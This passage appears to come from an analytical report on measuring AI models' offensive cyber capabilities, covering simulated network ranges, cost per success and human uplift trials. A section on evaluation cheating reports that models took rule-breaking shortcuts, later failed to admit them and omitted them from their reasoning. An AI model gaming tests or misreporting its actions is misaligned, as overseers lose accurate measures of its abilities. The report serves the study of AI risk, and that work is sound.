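Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is worth its price. It is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

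AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget, nearly every attempt fails, so almost all the money is wasted. With a very large one, much of the money goes on runs that have already made a fatal error or can't solve the problem. AISI's illustrative success rates, 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, give the same pattern if the rate rises by an equal amount each time the budget doubles. The table assumes that each attempt uses its whole budget, although a successful one would normally stop early.

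| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get the most from an evaluation without overspending. In this example that budget is about 3 million tokens, at which the model succeeds only 8% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would miss most of what the model could do. This budget is more relevant to a criminal who can choose among many targets and abandon the difficult ones. An attacker determined to get into one particular network would pay for a longer run if shorter ones didn't work.

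## Tests of whole intrusions in simulated networks

Most of AISI's evidence on token budgets comes from capture-the-flag tasks, which are often too short for an agent to fill its context window or to need a fact it found hours earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can chain dozens of steps across many machines.

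Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the company's own tests, explains that short tasks end before errors can accumulate or a bad strategy can lead to a dead end. Short tasks also don't test whether a model can fix a problem it caused earlier. A model may write code and analyse a network well, yet fail when it has to do both in the right order.

In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and did about as well as the humans on simple, one-step problems, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching a product for testing agents, and the models are now well out of date.

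### How a range scores progress

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can safely attempt a whole intrusion. AISI has experts arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps that starts once the attacker has initial access to the network. The evaluators count the steps each run completes, so a run that stops at step 20 scores higher than one that stops at step 5, although both failed. They can also plot the average number of steps completed against the tokens used, which gives a capability curve for a single long task.

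Other ranges score an agent by the strings it finds hidden on important machines, by the number of machines it controls, or by whether it reaches a single final objective. A single objective is the easiest to check but gives no credit for partial progress. None of these scores shows why a run stopped. For example, an agent that forgot a password gets the same score as one that never found it, because both stop at the same step.

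### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step, 20-hour attack on a corporate network mentioned earlier, from reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

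Mythos completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three full runs, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. In most attempts, Mythos therefore got little further than Opus did on average.

A small improvement per step could produce such a result. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of 95.4% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. Under these assumptions, Opus would finish about 22% of its runs and Mythos about 46%, but they finished 0% and 30%. Ten runs each are too few to rule out the assumptions, though some steps are probably much harder than others. An agent that gets better at the easy steps can raise its average without completing the range more often.

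Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, has only seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and could not complete the range, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in the model's training.

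| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The difference between three and six completions in ten could easily be chance. The completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

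Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would do against good defences.

The skills seem to carry over to real systems to some extent. In July 2026, AISI described using several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The chain was much shorter than the 32-step simulated attack, but it used weaknesses that nobody had planted.

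### Zero Energy

By then the undefended ranges were becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route to the objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate domains for office work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity.

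AISI spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

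The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. To succeed, they had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account. AISI told them this objective but gave them no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
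| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, so by a standard calculation with 95% confidence, its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. Even that lower bound is far above any success rate AISI had reported for The Last Ones.

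AISI says both Astra models treated the task as research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. This requires a model to run code and read the results in a loop, and to keep some record of its findings over many hours. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, possibly in part because those ranges contained a known route, so models had less need to do research.

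### Conditions that affected the Zero Energy result

The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The models still had no login details, but the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to fix the fault and test outside and inside starting positions separately.

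The mistake probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded, since all three presumably attacked the same network. But it may have helped the Astra models more if Sol did not notice it.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that limit cyber attacks in the public versions of the models.
- No security team watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to alarms.
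- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network's small size and simple layout could have made it easier or harder to attack. An attacker had less to search, but there were no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines to exploit. The network also ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now depend partly on cloud services. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up.

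AISI treats the results as a minimum for what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. That is reasonable for this range, but the models might do worse in a company with an alert security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, likewise did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given how those networks are typically protected.

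### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular builds its CyScenarioBench tests from real incidents. It works out the choices the attackers faced and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes with the conditions for each step. It then creates a new environment around that tree and keeps the environment private, so a model can't have seen the solution in training. Some environments include simulated employees, internal websites and monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

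The company distinguishes three levels of test. A task tests one skill, such as writing a piece of code. A path covers several steps along one branch of the tree, and a campaign allows several routes to the objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks and scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
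| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The two models performed about equally well on the single network tasks, but Astra's success rate on the scenarios was more than twice Sol's. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

Compounding errors could account for Sol's result, since a chain of 21 independent tasks, each with a 94% chance of success, succeeds 27% of the time. But by that reasoning Astra, which passed every individual network task, should have completed every scenario. It failed about 41% of the time, which suggests that the scenarios require something the individual tasks don't measure. This could be planning, keeping track of findings or recovering from mistakes. It could also be avoiding detection, since some scenarios include monitoring and Astra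 was hardly better than Sol at evading it. Irregular publishes only overall success rates for the scenarios, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Astra may also make mistakes that the individual tasks didn't reveal, because there are only 22 of them across all three types.

Irregular says that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model. The two probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also tested Astra on current, real software and hardware, where the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult group. AISI's network used strong settings throughout, but a chain of smaller weaknesses, along with the faulty router, may have been enough for the attack to succeed. Irregular worked with OpenAI, the model's developer, so its evaluation isn't fully independent.

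### Attack depth in RangeBench

AISI has published results for only three ranges, and Irregular for ten scenarios. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced many more by building the networks automatically. The system takes publicly known vulnerabilities, works out what access each gives an attacker, and links them so that one attack makes the next possible. It keeps only networks where an agent with written instructions has completed the whole chain. The resulting collection, RangeBench, has 1,148 networks built around 287 different chains.

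Each chain has three vulnerable machines in separate parts of the network, and an agent can reach the second only through the first and the third only through the second. A hidden objective on each machine shows how far the agent got. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with one attempt per network and a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main comparison, the agents were told which services to attack and what vulnerabilities those services had, but were given no attack code.

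| Model | Reached first machine | Reached all three | Finished after reaching the first | Average success per later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the runs that gained a foothold but never finished, which made up between a quarter and almost half of those that reached the first machine. They call this a gap in sustained compromise. The gap seems less dramatic in the last column of the table, which is the square root of the one before it. All four models did better on each later machine than on the first. Kimi-K3 reached the second machine in 87% of the runs that had reached the first, and the third in 87% of those that had reached the second.

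So success fell with depth because each extra machine was another chance to fail, and there is no sign that agents got worse as they went on. This doesn't rule out memory problems, because the runs that reached the second machine were probably on easier networks or had started unusually well, which would hide some decline. Three machines may also be too few for an agent to forget much.

Agents were slower on larger networks but only moderately less successful. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2% and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. The extra machines had nothing to do with the attack, so this result resembles the tests in which distractors made models less accurate. But the one-hour time limit may also have contributed. On the largest networks, the median run took 56.7 minutes for Kimi-K3 and 60 minutes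 for GLM-5.2, which means many agents must have reached the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reported median of 63.7 minutes exceeds it.

The agents' starting information mattered much more. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the chains when it had only an address and an objective, and 20.1% when it also had a map of the network. When it was also given the vulnerable services and the necessary passwords, it completed 55.7%. An agent's memory should hold facts like these late in an intrusion, so the comparison shows how valuable they are. It can't show how often an agent loses them, because an agent without this help may never find them.

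### Ranges with active defenders

A defender can change the network during an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same networks with and without AI agents that strengthen the machines' settings, look for intruders and respond to them. The first two rows below show results for the most effective defensive arrangement.

| Network | Attacker alone | Attacker against an AI defender |
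|---|---|---|
| Test network with 6 machines | All hidden strings found | None |
| Test network with 30 machines | All hidden strings found | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines taken | None |
| Company network exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken | About 6 of 13, at a third of the speed |

These effects are large, and they come from a fairly direct comparison on the same networks. In some arrangements, though, the defender had full control of every machine and could change all of them at once. A real security team can't shut systems down so freely, because employees depend on them. On the two test networks, the attacker also had only 60 minutes. The researchers come from Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in such agents and exercises.

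The quality of the defender also affected the outcome. A smaller model, alias2-mini, protected the test networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. In the company exercise, however, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Active defence also changes what an agent needs from its memory. A password that worked at step 4 may fail at step 20 if the defender has replaced it. An agent using a record like Intentest's, which never changes a fact once a test has confirmed it, could then keep trying the old password. To avoid this, the agent would have to note when it learned each fact and recheck old ones, which takes time and may raise more alarms. The attacker's results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* don't show how often it relied on outdated facts.

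Mythos Preview and the Astra models did not face a watchful defender in AISI's ranges. Irregular scored Sol at 51% and Astra at 52% for avoiding detection, which suggests that progress against such a defender may be slower than the Zero Energy results alone would imply.

### How cheating can inflate a score

An agent can also reach the objective without doing the work the evaluators meant to test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules, or acting outside the scope of the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common forms include searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system that isn't the target, and looking for the answer in the evaluation software. AISI does not assume the model intends to deceive anyone.

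Let S be the share of runs that succeed honestly, and let c be the share of the remaining runs in which the agent cheats successfully and nobody notices. The measured success rate is then

S + (1 − S) × c.

If c is 10%, cheating raises an honest rate of 80% only to 82%, but it raises an honest rate of 5% to 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure. Cheating therefore distorts results most on the hardest tasks, where evaluators look for the first signs of a new ability. It can also hide a weakness in memory, because an agent that obtains the final answer directly never needs the facts it should have carried from one step to the next.

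How much a shortcut distorts the result depends on how the range is scored. If the range checks 32 steps separately, an agent that skips to the end leaves a suspicious gap in the steps it completed. A range with one final objective, such as Zero Energy, gives a correct answer the same score however the agent got it, so evaluators can only detect a shortcut by reading the record of the run.

Every model that AISI examined for cheating attempted it in some runs. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the rate depends largely on how developers train them. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

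AISI uses a second model to search the records for cheating, but this may miss some cases. Staff also read the records for its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. Cheating is therefore less likely to explain the rise in scores over 2026. That conclusion still depends on staff recognising every shortcut, which will become harder as models find less obvious ones. AISI notes that cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

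For Zero Energy, AISI kept the internet off, which removed one common way to cheat. It also monitored the models separately to keep them within the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The models also used a faulty router, an opening that the designers had not intended. This doesn't seem to meet AISI's definition of cheating, because the router was inside the network that the models had permission to attack. The effect on the score is still similar to that of cheating, because the models could skip a part of the intrusion that AISI had meant to test.

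### What the tests reveal about memory and context

Success over 15 or 40 hours shows that an agent's memory was good enough for the task, but not how much of the success came from memory or whether the agent ever ran out of context. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy. The 270-turn agent in the earlier example processed about as many, and its whole history still fitted in a million-token window. With compaction at 130,000 tokens, as in AISI's other tests, the same total would have required about 17 summaries. The token total therefore doesn't show whether an agent relied on a long window or on summaries.

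GPT-6 Astra's much better retrieval from long texts could have helped it do better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, but Astra was also better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in Irregular's single tasks, where long context should matter little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees gains in cyber attacks as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. When all these abilities improve together, we can't tell by comparing models' range scores which of them was responsible for a higher score.

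The two versions of Mythos Preview come a little closer to a controlled comparison. They were the same model at different points in its training, so they probably had the same context window. If so, a longer window can't explain why only the newer version completed Cooling Tower. Further training could have taught it to use its context better, or to attack networks better.

Irregular's method is designed to record context drift, in which a model gradually loses track of the situation, and decisions that get worse as the context window fills. Irregular's post on Astra gives no figures for either, and the company says its measures of how well a model tracks the situation are still coarse.

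A better test would be to run one model on one range with several window sizes, and with its external memory on and off. The Last Ones would suit a model like Mythos Preview, which completed it in some runs but not others. Evaluators could look at the step where each failed run stopped and check whether the agent's earlier results already contained the fact it needed.

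## Trials of whether models help human attackers

In AISI's ranges, the models worked alone. Help Net Security notes that the Zero Energy evaluation did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Measuring that help, known as uplift, requires human participants as well as models.

### Uplift as a difference between groups

If one group of people attempts a task with a model and a comparable group attempts it without, and S is the share of each group that completes it, then

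uplift = S(with the model) − S(without the model).

Researchers can compare completion times in the same way. Assigning people to groups at random is the surest way to make the groups comparable, because differences in skill or motivation then even out on average. A study that does this is called a randomised controlled trial. The result can also be negative, since a model may waste people's time. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, in which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies, calls "uplift" a misnomer for this reason.

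The calculations below use differences in percentage points because they are easier to interpret than odds ratios. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is a gain of about 12 percentage points and roughly 3.5 times the original accuracy. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the number of correct answers per wrong answer, and when a model helps, it is always larger than the ratio of the success rates.

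An agent's uplift depends on who uses it, so its autonomous score can't replace this comparison. Suppose the agent completes 40% of a set of tasks by itself. Experts who complete 70% without it may gain nothing. A novice who completes 5% without it might reach 40% by letting the agent do everything, or stay at 5% because he can't set it up.

People also differ in how they divide the work with a model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages between contestants and an AI assistant in a live capture-the-flag contest, partly to find out who decided on the next step and how this changed over time. A person who takes the lead can correct the agent's bad plan or replace a good plan with a worse one, which can't happen when the agent runs alone.

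### How many people a trial needs

Small trials can miss large effects. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size. With n people in each group, a 50% success rate without the model, 80% power and the usual 5% two-sided test, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is about

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference between the groups.

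| People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 39 | 32 percentage points |
| 55 | 27 points |
| 78 | 22 points |
| 121 | 18 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

Researchers need four times as many people to halve the difference a trial can detect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would probably miss a model that raised the success rate from 50% to 65%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, a trial with 78 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 29 percentage points or more.

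A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that uplift is zero. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety evaluations, asks researchers to state what their uplift experiments have the statistical power to detect, especially when the sample is small.

Not all researchers think uplift studies should aim for statistical power. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies. It recommends detailed descriptions of how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. These descriptions can help explain why a model helped. But someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how much it helps, and a detailed description of twenty people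 can't show that.

### Meta's 2024 study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, reports an early study of people hacking with a language model. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and the rest in technical jobs in other fields. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B available as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from reconnaissance to gaining wider privileges.

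With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and took less than two minutes less on each. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. No non-expert finished either challenge.

Even the 22% is hard to interpret, because everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice. The measured change combines the effect of the model with the effect of having already done one challenge, and the study can't separate them. People could have done better the second time because they had learned from the first challenge, or worse because they were tired. Wan and colleagues list learning from the first stage as a possible confounder, along with time pressure when the second stage ran into participants' meetings. The experts presumably had less to learn from an hour of practice,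 which would fit with their failure to improve.

Reversing the order for a random half of the participants would have largely solved this. The change from the first hour to the second would then be U + P in one half and P − U in the other, and half the difference between those changes is U. But people who start with the model may learn from it and do better in the hour without it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, 2025) found signs of this when 58 people worked on phishing and intrusion detection, first with a model and then on their own. If that learning improves the second hour's result by C, the calculation gives U − C/2, which underestimates the uplift. Using separate groups with and without the model avoids this problem but requires more participants, because each person is no longer compared with themselves.

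Wan and colleagues ran Llama 3 models as autonomous attackers 85 times, and every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. But some non-experts in their human study reported that the chatbot reduced their mental effort and helped them learn faster. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3 was far weaker than current models.

### RAND's randomised trial for AISI

AISI commissioned a larger study from RAND, an American research non-profit. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to AI tools and the other half were the control group. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, because the aim was to learn about attackers below expert level.

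The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers arranged them into three complete attack chains of increasing difficulty. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used as chatbots.

RAND estimates that access to AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The trial was too small to make the novice estimate precise, and RAND describes the uplift estimates for completing whole chains as "generally statistically insignificant".

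RAND's summary doesn't state how many participants were novices or give confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably consistent with the data). As a rough estimate, if half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. If half of the novices without AI completed the chain, the 95% interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −4 to 40 points. For the technical participants, it would run from about −17 to 27. If the real uplift were 18 points, a comparison this small would give a statistically significant result only a little over a third of the time.

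RAND suggests that the larger estimate for novices may reflect skill-levelling, in which AI helps the least skilled people most. The evidence for this is even weaker, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates. Under the same assumptions, the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants has an interval from about −18 to 44 points.

On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. An insignificant result is more informative here, because if none of 78 people with AI complete a chain, the true success rate is probably below 4%, and the uplift can't be much more than that. The chatbots of 2025 evidently did not enable ordinary participants to complete these longer attacks in the time they had. A small gain could still matter outside the trial. If 1,000 people attempted such an attack and AI raised the success rate from zero to 3%, 30 more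 attacks would succeed.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, instead of helping equally with every step. One would expect roughly this pattern from a chatbot, because a general explanation may be enough early in an attack, but the right step later depends on what the attacker has found on that network. The chatbot has those facts only if the person notices them and types them in.

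Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers. If AI enables some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times make the AI group look slower, and the comparison understates the gain in speed. A fairer method would include everyone and treat those who ran out of time as taking at least the full period.

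### What the trial did and did not hold fixed

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models together with the safeguards an ordinary user would encounter. Someone with a model that never refuses might gain more, but how much more would depend on how often participants still got a useful answer after a refusal.

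Because the participants used several models, the estimates don't describe the effect of any one of them. A hosted model can also change during a trial. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the public models could run code and install tools when the team planned its study, but that the same model later refused more often. The team could no longer get the earlier version. If a provider withdraws a feature partway through a trial, the results combine the effects of two versions of the product.

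Trials can also understate uplift if people in the control group use AI anyway or read AI-written answers in a search engine. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI in this way, a true uplift of U is measured as (1 − c) × U. With c at 20%, a true uplift of 22.5 points would appear as 18. Paskov and colleagues found that some researchers give participants restricted laptops, block websites or let people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

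Experience with AI also matters. One interviewee thought a complete novice would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. RAND's result therefore describes particular people in late 2025. Real criminals are hard to recruit for a trial, and the participants who stood in for them may have been less motivated.

### RAND's re-test with Claude Code

Within a month of publishing the trial, RAND published a test that made the trial's results look dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it only simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and some light supervision, mainly to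 deal with programs that had stopped responding.

This is a striking change from a trial in which almost nobody completed the harder chains. But much more than the model had changed.

| | Randomised trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Product | Chatbots | An agent that ran its own code |
| Who did most of the work | The participants | The agent |
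| Who used the AI | Recruited participants | RAND researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Independent attempts | Each person worked on the challenges | One model used progress that another had made |

The change of product may matter as much as the change of model, because Claude Code could run and correct its own code without a person deciding which results to pass on to it. The re-test did not run Opus 4.6 as a plain chatbot with new participants, or Opus 4.1 as an agent, either of which would help to separate the two explanations.

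In one case, a model benefited from changes a different model had already made to the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in itself, because an agent might exploit a real system that its owners had only partly repaired in the same way. It also means that not every success started from the original conditions, so the short times and low costs may be slightly understated, although this probably doesn't explain why the agent solved everything.

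The re-test showed that people who gave no expert help could get an agent to solve the challenges, but despite its title, it did not measure novices. The result still gives a useful lower limit on uplift. If the agent succeeds with probability a after plain instructions, and a share u of novices can install it and leave it to work, their success rate with the agent is at least a × u. Almost no novice solved the harder chains alone, so uplift on those chains would be at least nearly a × u. RAND found that a was high but did not measure u. If the agent always succeeds, the lower limit is about 90 points when 90% of novices can use it, and about 20 points when only 20% can.

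An autonomous score is therefore a better guide to uplift when the agent needs less from its user. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find installing Claude Code daunting, but they expect, probably correctly, that this barrier will fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it. Real attackers also have to choose a target and avoid getting caught, which these challenges did not test. The target systems were passive, so RAND calls for future tests with active defenders.

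As with WormGPT, uplift also depends on what other AI people already have. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to compare it with an agent released a month earlier, and the new model may add very little. A company assessing its overall exposure to attack needs a baseline closer to no AI.

### When people choose their own group

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box ran for both human-only teams and teams with AI agents. Among the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of the 120 AI teams and 46% of the 958 human-only teams solved one or more. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since an interval that accounts only for sampling error runs from about 18 to 36 points. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the large sample doesn't make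 up for that.

But the teams chose whether to enter as human-only or AI teams, and those able to connect an agent to the contest may well have had more technical skill or enthusiasm than the average entrant. Suppose strong teams solve at least one challenge 80% of the time and weak teams 40%, with or without AI. If 15% of the human-only teams and about 83% of the AI teams were strong, 46% of the human-only teams and 73% of the AI teams would solve at least one challenge, even though AI made no difference. Those proportions are extreme, and AI probably did help many teams. Hack The Box's own account, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, credits AI with the higher output and recommends that employers train staff to use it, which is training the company sells.

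### A trial that varies context, memory and code execution

Neither of RAND's studies can show which features helped. Researchers could test this in a trial by switching each feature on and off separately while using the same model throughout.

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The scaffold limits the model to a small window | The model can use its full window |
| External memory | Nothing is stored outside the window | The scaffold stores findings and returns them when needed |
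| Code execution | The participant runs the code and pastes in the result | The scaffold runs the code and returns the result |

In a factorial design, the researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the eight combinations of having or lacking long context, memory and code execution. A ninth group would have no AI. The effect of memory is the average success rate in the four groups with memory minus the average in the four AI groups without it. The same results also give the effects of context and code execution, since every participant with AI counts in all three comparisons.

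The eight groups would need about 350 people in total, or 44 each, to reliably detect a 15-point effect of one feature. The features probably also interact. Memory should help most when the context window is small, much as Lewis found that a better scaffold helped most with the smallest window. Detecting a 15-point difference between memory's effect with a small window and its effect with a large one would take about 1,400 people. That may be too expensive, so the researchers might have to report such interactions as tentative.

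Measuring uplift itself requires the group without AI. With 88 people in that group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 26 points between it and any single combination of features. This comparison is much less precise than the comparison of features, but it would be enough if agents now help novices as much as RAND's re-test suggests.

As in tests of agents alone, each simulated attack should be long enough for memory to matter, and some late steps should depend on facts found early. Success rates in pilot runs should be well away from 0% and 100%. Scoring the steps completed would also help, because many participants may fail to finish. An eight-hour task for 438 people would take about 3,500 hours of participants' time.

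A human participant can take notes, remember a password and remind the model of it, so external memory may make less difference to a person with a chatbot than to an agent working alone. A model's ability to run code might matter more than it seems to in tests of experts, because a novice may not know how to run a program or which part of an error message to copy. Researchers could use session logs to check whether the participant or the model supplied each important fact. The detailed description that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends would be most useful here.

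The researchers would also have to keep the model version and its safeguards fixed, since refusals might otherwise differ between groups. A chatbot may refuse to explain an attack in one reply, while an agent receives many small requests that each look harmless. The researchers could sort participants by security skill and experience with AI, then divide each category evenly between the groups. Each participant should have only one combination of features throughout the trial, which avoids the order effect in Meta's study.

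Running the same eight combinations without a person would add little to the cost. In combinations where the participant normally runs the code, a neutral operator could run it without offering advice, as in the 2023 PentestGPT experiment. If novices with an agent do no better than the agent alone, they are contributing little, and if they do worse, they are hindering it. These runs would also keep the trial useful for longer, because researchers can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. Repeating the human part requires new participants, and by the time RAND published its trial, the models in it were out of date.

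## The same features in ordinary products, and their recorded misuse

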